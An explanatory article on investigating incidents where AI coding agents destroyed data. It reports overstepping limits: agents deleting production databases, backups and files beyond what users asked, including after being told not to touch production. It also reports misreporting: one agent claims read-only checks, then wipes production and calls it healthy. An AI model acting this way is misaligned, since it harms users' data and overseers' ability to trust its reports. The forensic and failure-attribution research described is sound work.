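The evidence looked strong, and Bob (2026), summarising it the next day in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, treated the cause as settled. Git's history of branch movements had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals. A file monitor had detected Git's lock files appearing at each reset. Checks of running processes had found no separate Git program, only Claude Code, whose compiled program contained functions for fetching from a remote server. Bob concluded that Claude Code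 was probably performing the resets internally through a code library.

The person who filed the issue then found that the resets came from a tool they had built, not from Claude Code, and posted an update. They were running the tool locally for testing. When its settings pointed to a local working directory, it reset that directory every time it checked the remote server.

Most of the original observations were compatible with this. The regular intervals showed that a timer was involved, but not which program it belonged to. The file monitor recorded that files had changed, but not what had changed them. The process checks ran every tenth of a second, and a Git command can start and finish between two checks. One commenter correctly said that Claude Code contained no code to run this command, but wrongly guessed that the user had asked Claude to schedule it. Closing Claude Code and waiting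 for the next reset could have separated these explanations early on, as could replacing the `git` program with a wrapper that recorded which process had called it.

Sometimes the product around the model is responsible. Razumovskiy, in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, reported losing all uncommitted changes during an active agent session. A reply on Cursor's forum said that the editor's checkpoints don't use these commands, and that an internal workspace operation appeared to have run them without asking. The reply described this as a known class of problem and said `git stash pop` should bring the changes back. Someone reading only the agent's tool calls would have found no sign of the commands and might have concluded that the user ran them.

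The editor's own application log can offer clues in such cases. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, another user reported that Cursor kept rewriting files with the same content. Someone who replied on the forum found in Cursor's application log that the processes that run its extensions were restarting about every five minutes, which matched the timing of the rewrites. They suspected that the editor's window was reopening in a loop, but said the log didn't prove it.

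### Recording the effects directly

A system trace can fill much of this gap if it was already running when the failure happened. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to events inside the operating system's kernel. Tools such as `execsnoop` use it to record every program that starts, with its arguments. Because `execsnoop` responds to each event, it records short-lived programs that a check every tenth of a second can miss.

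These are the arguments after the shell has made its replacements. In the Mythic Society case, such a trace would have shown `rm` being run on a list of top-level folders, although some tools cut long lists short. For the repeated resets, it would have recorded a `git` process and its parent if the testing tool had called the `git` program. AgentSight, an eBPF tool made for AI agents, also captures the traffic between the agent and the model, so an investigator can connect a process with the model response that came before it.

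A trace that records only which programs start still misses some of what those programs do. If an agent deletes a folder with Python's `shutil` library, the trace shows Python starting and no `rm`. To see those deletions, the investigator has to trace file operations, which produces far more data. Neither kind of trace keeps a copy of the deleted files. If the agent damaged a remote database, the investigator needs records from the database or cloud provider.

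Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate area and leaves the original unchanged until the user commits the changes. Deleting a file only marks it as deleted in the agent's view. YoloFS also records each change in a journal, whichever program made it, and marks a snapshot after every operation. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but the journal keeps the abandoned steps.

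The paper illustrates this with a build that deletes the user's private key. Shortened slightly, the journal looks like this:

| Journal entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `S main.c` | A new version of `main.c` |
| `P post-edit` | Snapshot after the edit |
| `D ~/.ssh/id_rsa` | The private key deleted |
| `S main` | A new file, `main`, from the build |
| `P post-build` | Snapshot after the build |

The session log would contain only the build command. In the journal, the deletion falls between the two snapshots, so it happened during the build, not during the earlier edit.

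To test the design, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task and left them in place, but they were still waiting for the user's review and had not reached the real disk. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it, at 99%, and needed fewer interactions with the user. Eleven tasks are too few to predict how often agents would catch their own mistakes elsewhere. The user's protection depends less on that rate, because changes wait for review even when the agent notices nothing.

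YoloFS would probably have made the `~/` deletion reversible if it had been available on a Mac. It runs only on Linux, so it would not have covered the Codex or junction cases either. It also can't undo a read, which matters when an agent exposes a password or key, so it checks permissions before the agent opens a file and can ask the user to decide. It doesn't cover changes on remote machines.

The journal's entries also lack process names. They contain only the path and the type of change, so an investigator can use them to narrow a deletion down to one operation but not to tell which of several programs performed it. A system trace of the same session could supply that name. The journal would still be useful in a case like the repeated resets. If the testing tool had been running outside YoloFS, its resets would have changed the real files without creating journal entries, and the investigator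 would have had a reason to look beyond the agent.

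## Rebuilding the sequence of a failure

The command that destroyed the data is usually easy to find, since someone has noticed the damage and the command is near the end of the log. The events that led to it are harder to reconstruct. Often an earlier step failed unnoticed, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. An investigator can find that step by writing down, for each action, what the agent assumed and what was actually true.

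### From log files to a timeline

Investigators must first stop the agent and whatever it started, because a command can keep running in the background after the harness is closed. Before anyone attempts a repair, they should copy the records, including the main log, the subagent files, the harness's saved copies of edited files and any exported data. The copies should go to a different disk, because new files can overwrite the contents of deleted ones. Nobody should resume the session to ask the agent what happened until the copies exist, since resuming adds to the same log file.

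Evidence outside the log can disappear sooner than the log itself. Restoring a database from a backup gets users working again, but it replaces the tables that would have shown how the data went missing. Recording the condition of those tables first takes only a few minutes.

The investigator then merges the main log and the subagent logs into one timeline. Within each file, the order of the lines is the best guide to the sequence of events, and the investigator needs timestamps only to fit the files together. A subagent's steps come after the call that started it and before the main agent received its final message. All times should be in UTC. Claude Code's logs already use UTC, but Git and many system tools show local time.

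The next step is to mark every row where the agent changed something or could have. File edits are easy to recognise. Shell commands need more care because a command's name may not show what it does. In the Wisp case below, a subcommand called `diff` emptied a production database. A script counts as a change until someone has read it. The user's actions belong in the timeline too, even though no tool call records them. Each marked row also needs its result, which may be a success, an error, a rejection or no output.

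Records from outside the session log get their own rows in the timeline. Git history, file modification times, a cloud provider's audit log and the creation times of database entries are useful because neither the model nor the harness wrote them.

Two more columns allow a comparison between what the agent believed and what was true after each step. The first column lists what the agent stated in its text or assumed in its next command. For example, an agent that runs `cd build` is assuming that a folder called `build` exists. The second column should list only facts that some record shows. If there is no such record, the entry should be "unknown" or a clearly marked inference. The second column should not say "folder created" just because the agent reported creating the folder, since the two columns would always agree if the agent's reports were treated as fact.

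The investigator looks closely at the first row where the columns differ. This difference may not meet the stricter definition of the failure's cause, because an agent can work for an hour with a false belief that does no harm. The investigator then checks whether each later change would have been harmless if the belief had been true. If so, the change is a consequence of the first error. Otherwise, the agent made a second mistake that needs its own explanation.

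### The files that Gemini CLI moved

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, lost his files while using Gemini CLI. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, he described himself as a curious product manager, not a developer.

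Gupta published his transcript on GitHub, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which dates the loss to 21 July, links to it. Readers picked the commands apart in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. Their quotations and Vanlightly's summary give this sequence, in which `..` means the parent folder, here the Windows desktop:

| Step | What the agent did | What it believed afterwards | What was true |
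|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried to rename its current folder | The rename had failed | The rename had failed |
| 2 | Ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The new folder existed | Probably no new folder (inferred from its later absence) |
| 3 | Ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files were in the new folder | The files had left the old folder; whereabouts unknown |
| 4 | Tried to move the remaining subfolders one by one | The subfolders were there too | Whereabouts unknown |
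| 5 | Listed the old folder and found it empty | The move was complete | The old folder was empty |
| 6 | Tried to undo the move when Gupta asked | The files were waiting in the new folder | The agent could not find the folder or the files |

The columns first differ at step 2. In the standard Windows command prompt, `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent that sees no output can assume success. The exit code, a number that every command returns when it ends, is more reliable because zero means success and anything else means failure. An investigator would therefore want the tool result for step 2 exactly as the harness recorded it.

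One Hacker News reader suggested that the harness had blocked `mkdir` because the parent folder was outside the agent's workspace. This fits the agent's repeated statements that it could only access files inside the project directory. Running the same command in the same version of Gemini CLI would test the idea.

The check in step 5 could not have revealed the error, because the old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or lost. The agent would have had to look at the destination to tell the difference, and the limit on where it could work may explain why it didn't. When it searched for the files in step 6, it had no correct location to start from.

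Everything after step 2 follows from the belief that the folder existed. If it had existed, the two rounds of moves would have done what Gupta asked.

### What the transcript leaves open

The transcript is good evidence for the order of the commands, what the agent wrote between them, and the failed search. It is weaker evidence that `mkdir` failed. The agent only inferred this from the missing folder, writing that the command had "likely failed silently".

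The transcript also doesn't show for certain what happened to the files. The best-known explanation, from Gupta's write-up, is that they overwrote one another until only the last was left. The AI Incident Database repeats this explanation, but Gupta warned that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had written that part with the help of AI.

This kind of overwriting does happen, and three files are enough to show it. Suppose a folder contains `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and someone moves them one at a time to `..\archive`, which doesn't exist.

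| Command | What `archive` is before the command | What `archive` is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\archive` | Nothing | A file with the contents of `a.txt` |
| `move b.txt ..\archive` | A file with the contents of `a.txt` | A file with the contents of `b.txt` |
| `move c.txt ..\archive` | A file with the contents of `b.txt` | A file with the contents of `c.txt` |

This happens because `move` puts a file inside the target only if the target is an existing folder. Otherwise, it treats the target as the file's new name. The person ends up with one file called `archive`, and the other two are gone. On Linux, `mv` does the same when it runs once per file. Windows normally prompts before overwriting a file, except in a batch script, so the example assumes that no prompt appeared. A backslash at the end of the target prevents the problem, because Windows then reports that it can't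 find the path.

A Cursor user seems to have lost 883 files in a similar way. According to the user's forum post, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent wrote a renaming script for the wrong shell, and files overwrote each other. The agent had not checked how many files there were or whether any two would get the same new name.

Gupta's case fits less well. His agent moved the files with a single `move *`, and readers disagreed about what that command does. One reported that it fails on Windows with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another said that Windows creates the missing folder and moves everything into it. Neither result would destroy the files. The readers may have used different shells, since `move` is a different command in PowerShell than in the older command prompt. Gupta's file is labelled as a PowerShell conversation,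 but the label may only describe the window he typed in, and the harness may have run its commands in another shell.

The overwriting theory also predicts that a file called `anuraag_xyz project` would remain on the desktop. A reader who went through the transcript pointed out that the command output shows no such file, and argued that if Gemini CLI had run all the moves it displayed, something should have been left at the destination.

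So "whereabouts unknown" has to stay in the table. The files may have overwritten each other, the harness may have run something different from what it displayed, or the files may still have existed somewhere the agent didn't search. Gupta could have searched the whole disk for one of the file names. Windows also usually keeps a journal of recent file changes, including renames and deletions, and checking it would have been more useful than arguing further about the transcript.

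### A destroy command that worked as designed

In Gupta's session, a command probably failed and the agent took it for a success. In the DataTalks.Club case, the decisive command worked as designed, so a search for errors would have missed it.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with online courses. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a second site, AI Shipping Labs, on the same Amazon cloud infrastructure. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Claude had advised against this, but Grigorev thought separate setups weren't worth the cost and trouble.

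Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* describes as a map from that description to the resources that exist. He had just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as though nothing existed and began creating duplicates of his resources. He noticed and stopped it partway.

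He then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While the agent worked through the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool, he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the current Terraform folder, replacing the active state file with the production one. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev agreed.

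`terraform destroy` removes whatever the current state file lists, so the same two words meant different things at different points in the session:

| Moment | What the active state file described | What `terraform destroy` would have removed |
|---|---|---|
| New laptop, before the agent ran Terraform | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Terraform created the duplicates | The duplicates | The duplicates |
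| After the agent unpacked the archive | The production system | The production system |

Grigorev and the agent both acted as if the second row still applied. If the archive completely replaced the active state, the new state no longer listed any duplicates still running, so the command would have left them running and removed everything else.

It deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of records, along with the network, the servers and the load balancers. According to Gruntwork, a company that sells infrastructure tools, the automated backups were also deleted because the deletion request allowed it. Grigorev upgraded his Amazon support plan, and Amazon found a snapshot it could restore. Recovery took about a day.

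Looking for the first row where belief and state differ leads here to the missing state file. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, calls the set-up mistake on the new laptop the root cause. But Grigorev had noticed the resulting duplicates and was having them removed. Gruntwork places the real failure later, when the old archive replaced the active state. The table supports Gruntwork's reading about the deletion, because a `destroy` before that replacement would have removed only duplicates. An investigator should therefore note when someone corrects a false belief, and look for the first one that nobody corrected before the damage. The missing state file still belongs in the account, since Grigorev wouldn't have brought the archive over if the file hadn't been missing.

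The published accounts also disagree about the agent's last proposal. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev quotes the agent as saying "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy", and then arguing that this would be cleaner and simpler. In this version, deleting the resources one by one had stopped working. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev has the agent calling one-by-one deletion "boring", which suggests that it was merely tedious. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent read the restored state file and cleared everything in order to set it up correctly. The session log would settle this and show whether Terraform printed a list of resources before deleting them, as it does by default. If that list is in the log, it probably named the production database before anyone confirmed the deletion.

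### Repairs that make the damage larger

The two sessions escalated in a similar way. Nobody checked the result of an action, the next action relied on that result, and when something didn't match expectations, the agent chose a command that affected more than the previous one. Gemini CLI went from creating one folder to moving every file, and then to moving the remaining subfolders. Claude Code went from deleting resources by name to deleting everything listed in a state file.

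The same thing can happen with a single file. In frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread, a GitHub Copilot user describes an agent that garbled part of a file because it got the format of an edit wrong. The agent decided to delete the file and recreate it from memory, but its context no longer held enough of the original, so the attempted repair removed the rest of the file too.

Agents probably widen the scope because a narrow repair has just failed. Some of Grigorev's duplicates wouldn't delete cleanly, and a command that works on a whole group avoids dealing with each obstacle separately. An agent has to know a server's ID to delete it individually, but it can use a wildcard or `destroy` without knowing what is in the group, so a mistaken belief about the system does far more harm.

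The investigator can look through a timeline for an error followed by a change of method, then compare how many things each command could act on. The agent's wording sometimes helps. Another reader in the thread gets nervous when Claude writes "Let's try a different approach", because Claude tends to write it when something makes the task impossible and it should stop. Gemini wrote the same sentence after it failed to rename the folder. Searching for the phrase will also turn up many harmless retries.

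Repairs sometimes work. A third reader asked Claude to remove an unused function, and the agent deleted the whole source file instead. It noticed the mistake and ran `jj undo`, a command in the version-control tool Jujutsu that reverses the last operation. The reader considered this the wrong command, but it more or less worked because he had told the agent to commit after every terminal command, which left a saved copy from just before the mistake. Such anecdotes can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that, for each attempted repair, the investigator should check whether an untouched copy existed at that point and separate the losses caused by the original error from those the repair added.

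### Dating a database wipe from two sides

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a case in which the session log alone would have been misleading. The July 2026 post is a first-hand account on the company blog of Wisp, which sells a blogging platform. A returning user logged in and got a new account. The production database was empty, but the application logs showed no mass deletion and the recent code changes included nothing suspicious.

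Wisp's team started with the database itself. It ran on Postgres, which keeps a catalog, a set of internal tables that describe all the others. The team managed the structure of the database with Prisma, a tool that applies scripts called migrations and records each one in a table of its own. Several observations narrowed down what had happened:

| What the team found | What it suggested |
|---|---|
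| Three rows in the `User` table, all created after the suspected time | No earlier data had survived |
| Prisma's table of applied migrations was missing | Something had rebuilt the structure, since deleting data would have left this table alone |
| Postgres's row estimate was -1 for every business table | Postgres had not gathered statistics since the tables were created |
| The counters of deleted rows were near zero | No command had deleted the rows individually |
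| Data belonging to a separate agent framework was intact | The command had affected only what Prisma managed |

Wisp slightly overstates the evidence by calling the row estimates unambiguous. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, also resets the estimate to -1 in recent versions of Postgres and doesn't add to the deletion counter. The missing migrations table is better evidence, because emptying a table doesn't remove it. The number of rows ever inserted would also help, since a truncated table keeps its old count while a new table starts from zero.

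The team then looked for how a Prisma command could have reached production. The automated deployment system used only two Prisma commands, neither of which resets a database, and the cloud provider's audit logs showed no restore or maintenance at the time. But a developer's machine had a leftover working copy of the repository, and Claude Code had been running in it. The copy's `.env` file, which stores settings and passwords, contained production credentials with full owner rights.

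There were nearly 2,000 session logs on the machine. The team searched them for Prisma commands known to be destructive and found one file whose modification time fell within the right period. It contained this command:

```bash
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

`migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure. It uses a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma wipes and rebuilds. The agent had given the production address for both the database to inspect and the shadow database, so Prisma wiped production.

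The search succeeded partly by luck. Wisp's published list of search terms includes `migrate reset`, `migrate dev` and `db push`. The fatal command matches none of the terms on the list, so the file must have matched because of other text in the same session. Searching by time and working directory would have been safer, because the investigator wouldn't have needed to know in advance which command was dangerous.

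The agent's text shows how far its understanding was from the facts. Just before the command, it had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Just afterwards, it reported that production was completely healthy. Anyone who filled in the "what was true" column from the agent's report would have ruled this session out.

The log and the database now provided independent evidence of when the event happened. The log recorded the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the oldest row in the new `User` table dated from 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51. Wisp says this agreement made its reconstruction certain.

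The 72 seconds alone show less than that. The new account proves that the wipe happened before 14:33:51, but it doesn't establish an earliest time. For that, the team would need the last sign of the old data, such as the last page the application served to an existing customer. The two times come from different clocks, one on a laptop and one on a server, so someone should check that the clocks agree. The log records the time of the request, so any wait for approval would have come after it.

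The case is convincing because the timing fits the other evidence, and any other cause would have to fit all of it too. The command could have wiped the database, the agent had the credentials, only the parts that Prisma managed were lost, and the first new account appeared just after the command.

### Getting files back from the log

A session log can sometimes help recover some of the lost work as well as explain the loss. When Claude Code creates a file with its writing tool, the tool call contains the whole text. When it edits a file, the call contains the old passage, the new passage and whether to replace every occurrence. A program can rebuild the files as they stood at any point in the session by repeating these calls in their original order in an empty folder.

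The project blog Unratified describes rebuilding Git history from a session log after three sessions and about ten hours of work without a commit. The files still existed but had no history. A script replayed the writes and edits in the 7.5 MB log and produced one commit for each session. The post, which an AI agent helped write, doesn't report how closely the result matched the real files.

The hypothetical example below shows where the method fails. The agent creates a two-line settings file and makes one of its later changes through the shell.

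| Time | Logged action | Real file afterwards | Replayed file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Write `retries = 3` and `timeout = 10` | `retries = 3`, `timeout = 10` | `retries = 3`, `timeout = 10` |
| 10:05 | Edit `retries = 3` to `retries = 5` | `retries = 5`, `timeout = 10` | `retries = 5`, `timeout = 10` |
| 10:08 | Run `python tune.py` in the shell | `retries = 5`, `timeout = 30` | `retries = 5`, `timeout = 10` |
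| 10:12 | Edit `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 60` | `retries = 5`, `timeout = 60` | Edit fails because the old text is missing |

The log doesn't record what the script changed, so the replay has no new text to apply at 10:08. The failure at 10:12 shows that something outside the editing tools changed the file between 10:05 and 10:12. Without that last edit, the replay would have produced the wrong timeout without reporting an error.

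An investigator can fill some of these gaps. If the agent read the file after 10:08, the tool result contains the file's text, and the replay can restart from there. If `tune.py` still exists and always gives the same result, the investigator can run it on the replayed copy, preferably on a disposable machine. A file that existed before the session needs a starting version, either from Git or from a complete read of the file in the log. The replay should include edits recorded in the subagent files and leave out any edits that failed or that the user rejected.

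Some files never pass through the log. Unratified gives the example of a 260 MB trained model that a program had produced and Git was set to ignore. The log contained the project's code but not the model. Files that the user edits or moves by hand are missing for the same reason.

When comparing the replay with a surviving copy, it helps to count missing files separately from files with the wrong contents. Unratified's first scoring method combined the two, so it would have marked the first session's replay as badly wrong just because it lacked files that only the later sessions had created.

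A tool's own Undo button may miss the same changes that a replay misses. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a post by _Z11 on Google's developer forum, reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity ran a script that emptied the files, and that Undo did not bring them back. The user's list of requested fixes suggests that the script opened each file for writing before reading it, and in Python, opening a file for writing normally empties it immediately. The person who replied on the forum couldn't reproduce the problem. If the report is right, replaying earlier edits could recover files that the agent had written itself, but the rest would have to come from Git or a backup.

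Gupta could not have restored the files from Gemini CLI's log, because the agent had moved them without writing their contents. But the files came from a folder called `claude-code-experiments`, so Claude Code had probably written many of them, and its logs of those earlier sessions may still have contained their full text.

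## Finding the step that caused the failure

The first row of a timeline where the agent's belief doesn't match the facts is a good candidate for the step that caused the failure, but it isn't always the right one. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution. Since 2025 they have published collections of failed trajectories with the responsible step marked, along with programs that try to find it. Most of these trajectories come from agents that look things up and answer questions, often in teams, and only a minority come from coding agents. The programs' scores are therefore only a rough guide to how well they would find the step that led a coding agent to wipe a database.

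### What makes a step decisive

Suppose a failed session has steps 1 to T. Replace step t with a correct step, leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the agent continue from there. If R(t) is the outcome, the decisive step t* is:

```text
t* = the smallest t for which R(t) is a success
```

Applied literally, this formula can pick a step that wasn't a mistake. In the invented session with the old build output, the agent tried to run a cleanup script that didn't exist, then ran `rm -rf build data`, which deleted `data`, a folder the user had never mentioned. The run would have succeeded if that command had been replaced with `rm -rf build`, but also if the earlier, sensible attempt to run the script had been replaced. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. Here that correctly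 identifies the `rm -rf build data` command, but the method requires someone to decide which steps were errors.

The replacement is also hypothetical. Models' responses vary between runs, so a corrected step might lead to success in seven runs out of ten, and the formula doesn't account for corrections that work only some of the time. An investigator can test a candidate step by correcting it and rerunning the session from there, but many attribution programs only ask a language model to predict what would have happened.

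There may be several steps where a correction would have prevented the failure, as with the unchecked `mkdir` and the later `move *` in the Gemini CLI case. Choosing the earliest is a convention for breaking ties. There may also be no single step where a correction would be enough. If an agent writes a database script with two unrelated bugs, and either would corrupt the data, fixing only one still leaves a failure. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining the target as the smallest set of steps that would recover the expected result if corrected together, although it mostly uses sets of one.

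Later steps often repeat the original error and look worse than it did. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In its example, a web agent's wrong click at step 12 led to an irrelevant page, and the agent's attempts to recover went wrong too. Anyone who judged each step separately could easily blame one of those attempts instead of the click.

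Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later step should have caught a mistake but missed it, they blame the later step. The choice of definition matters a lot for destructive commands. Suppose an agent writes a wrong path into a deletion script at step 3, a reviewing agent approves the script at step 5, and the harness runs it at step 6. Step 3 is decisive under the correction definition, and step 5 is decisive under Chen and colleagues' rule about missed checks. Their formula is stricter than that rule because it requires every possible continuation to fail. Under the formula, step 6 would be decisive, since something could still have stopped the script until it ran. An incident report that names a decisive step should therefore also state which definition it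 uses.

### Who&When and its three procedures

The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, of which 126 come from agent teams that a program assembled and 58 from hand-built systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The benchmark came with three procedures for getting a language model to find the step:

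- The model reads the whole log at once and names a step.
- The model receives the log one step at a time and judges whether each new step is the decisive error.
- The model says which half of the log contains the error, and the procedure repeats with that half until one step is left. This binary search needs five answers for a log of 32 steps.

A model that reads a long log all at once can overlook a detail in the middle, while a model that goes step by step has to judge each step before seeing its consequences. In binary search, one wrong answer early on discards the half that contains the error.

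The original results are now out of date. Chen and colleagues report that reading the whole log at once identified the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of cases, but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. Reading the log one step at a time identified the right step more often.

Current models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on Who&When logs in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both found the exact step in 50.79% of the logs from automatically assembled teams, which average nine steps. On logs from hand-built systems, which average 29 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 25.00% and Opus 5 in 35.71%, while Opus 4.8 did best with 39.29%. The percentages for hand-built systems are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, where each log changes a score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the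 models means little.

It is also unsettled which of the three procedures works best. Binary search did best with all three 2026 models that Deng and colleagues tested on Who&When. But in Chen and colleagues' tests on other logs, it did worst, scoring 12.9% compared with 28.1% for reading everything at once.

### Checking steps and tracing their effects

Newer programs try to give the model better material to reason from than the raw log. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates constraints, which are rules that a correct run would satisfy. The program checks them at each step and records every violation with the evidence for it. A language model then reads this list and picks the critical step.

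In the invented deletion example, one constraint might be that the agent deletes only what the user named, and another might be that every figure in the final report comes from a tool result. The command `rm -rf build data` violates the first, and the unsupported claim that 3.1 GB is free violates the second. The model still has to identify the deletion, rather than the false figure, as the cause of the damage.

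A person can easily check a violation list, but the list can't include violations of rules nobody thought of. A rule against writing to production would have caught Wisp's `migrate diff` command only if the check took into account that the command wipes its scratch database.

FALAT looks at how steps depend on each other. It works in four stages:

1. A language model describes how the task ought to go, using the task, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, so the agent's own mistaken reasoning can't influence this description.
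2. The model summarises the log in sections and marks steps that depart from the description, contain an internal mismatch, or affect the outcome.
3. It labels the links between the marked steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, have nothing to do with it, or introduce a new error. The program drops steps whose effects never reached the final result.
4. For up to three remaining steps, the model judges whether the error started there and whether correcting it would have saved the run. It then compares the winner with its neighbours, because a model that has settled on an answer tends to defend it.

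In the invented session, the deletion would count as a new error and the final report as a step that builds on it. FALAT's best scores on Who&When were 46.0% for short logs and 29.1% for long ones. Rafi and colleagues point out that every stage depends on a language model's judgment, so a mistake in one stage can carry into the next.

DeFA builds two graphs. One shows which steps used the output of which earlier steps, including links between tool calls and their results. The other shows how suspected errors spread along those links. In one Who&When example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings:

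| Step | What happened | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | An agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place | The information was correct |
| 16 | Another agent compared the rankings, left out *Demon Slayer*, and put the eleventh film in the top ten | The error began here |
| 19 | The system reported five shared films, although there were six | The wrong count carried through |

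Comparing the table with how the agent used it points to step 16, which is also the step the annotators chose. Someone searching backwards from the wrong answer would reach step 19 first, and might suspect that the retrieval at step 12 was incomplete. The same comparison works for a coding session, where the investigator can check each command against the tool results before it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

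Programs for failure attribution need many labelled examples, and labelling them by hand is slow. *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead creates failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and injecting an error there. This produced 12,326 failed trajectories, and the decisive step in each is known from the start. The successful original shows what a correct step would have looked like, so there is little of the usual doubt about what should replace the wrong one.

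Programs find these planted errors much more easily than errors that agents make on their own. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, tested one program on both kinds. RecordRoute doesn't ask a language model for a judgment. It turns each record of a log into a long list of numbers showing which words, word pairs and short strings of letters the record contains, with more weight for rare ones. It then learns a weight for each number and adds up the results:

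```text
score of a record = sum of (weight × number)
```

During training, the program adjusts its weights so that the decisive record in each log scores higher than the other records in that log. On a new log, it scores every record once and picks the one with the highest score, which takes about nine milliseconds. The program learns what decisive records tend to look like, but it does not explain why the session failed.

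RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.86% of the 6,257 text trajectories from Who&When Pro, but in only 27.06% of the 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' collection. The table also includes ASCon and StepFinder, two rival programs trained on labelled failures, and Qwen2.5-14B, a language model without such training. Its Who&When Pro figures are averages over eight agent frameworks, so RecordRoute's is slightly lower than 90.86%.

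| Method | Planted errors (Who&When Pro) | Natural errors (TraceElephant) |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.50% | 27.06% |
| ASCon | 77.06% | 18.81% |
| StepFinder | 73.28% | 11.01% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.34% | 23.85% |
| Random choice | 31.11% | 8.72% |

Part of the gap comes from trajectory length. The planted trajectories have about six records each and the natural ones about 27, so even a random guess is more likely to be right on the planted set. *ReCast* (2026) counts up to 59 candidate steps in a single TraceElephant trajectory.

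An error is also easier to find when it is in the last step, because no later steps repeat it. A rule that always names the last step is right 49.38% of the time across all the trajectories with planted errors, but only 2.29% of the time on TraceElephant.

Planting errors may also leave traces in the wording. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the Who&When Pro records, RecordRoute still found 86.75% of the errors, so it needed little information about their content. When they tested it on agent frameworks that were missing from its training data, its accuracy fell to 49.03%, no better than always naming the last step. The injected steps may differ in form from the steps around them, in ways that vary by framework. Alternatively, certain kinds of record, such as final answers, may contain the error more often.

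RecordRoute also had far more planted errors to learn from, with roughly 5,000 training trajectories against 174. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because methods without such training show it too. Deng and colleagues tested the following methods with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Each range covers the exact-step scores of all three models.

| Method | Natural errors (Who&When) | Planted errors (300 from Who&When Pro) |
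|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Step by step | 22.3–27.2% | 66.0–71.7% |
| Binary search | 31.5–37.5% | 64.3–70.3% |
| AgentRx | 35.9–39.7% | 63.7–69.0% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

The table also suggests that the newer methods help mainly with natural errors. AgentRx finds more than twice as many of these as reading the whole log does, but the two methods do about equally well on planted errors.

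A planted error is a single fault in a run that was otherwise going well. Real failures can start with a vague request, grow out of several small misjudgments, or involve a task the agent couldn't have completed. Someone investigating a deleted database should expect results closer to the scores on natural failures. At RecordRoute's rate on TraceElephant, the top-ranked step would be the wrong one nearly three times out of four.

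### What a fuller record adds

Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs, such as its instructions and the messages in its context. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the decisive step from the outputs alone. In response, they built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that includes each agent's full input, the tool results and a description of the system. Of these failures, 44 come from SWE-Agent, a coding agent.

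They then removed parts of the record to measure how much each mattered. With everything available, a program that could look things up in the log found the exact step in 30% of cases. That fell to 23% without the description of the system, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent depended less on these parts, falling from 66% to 54%.

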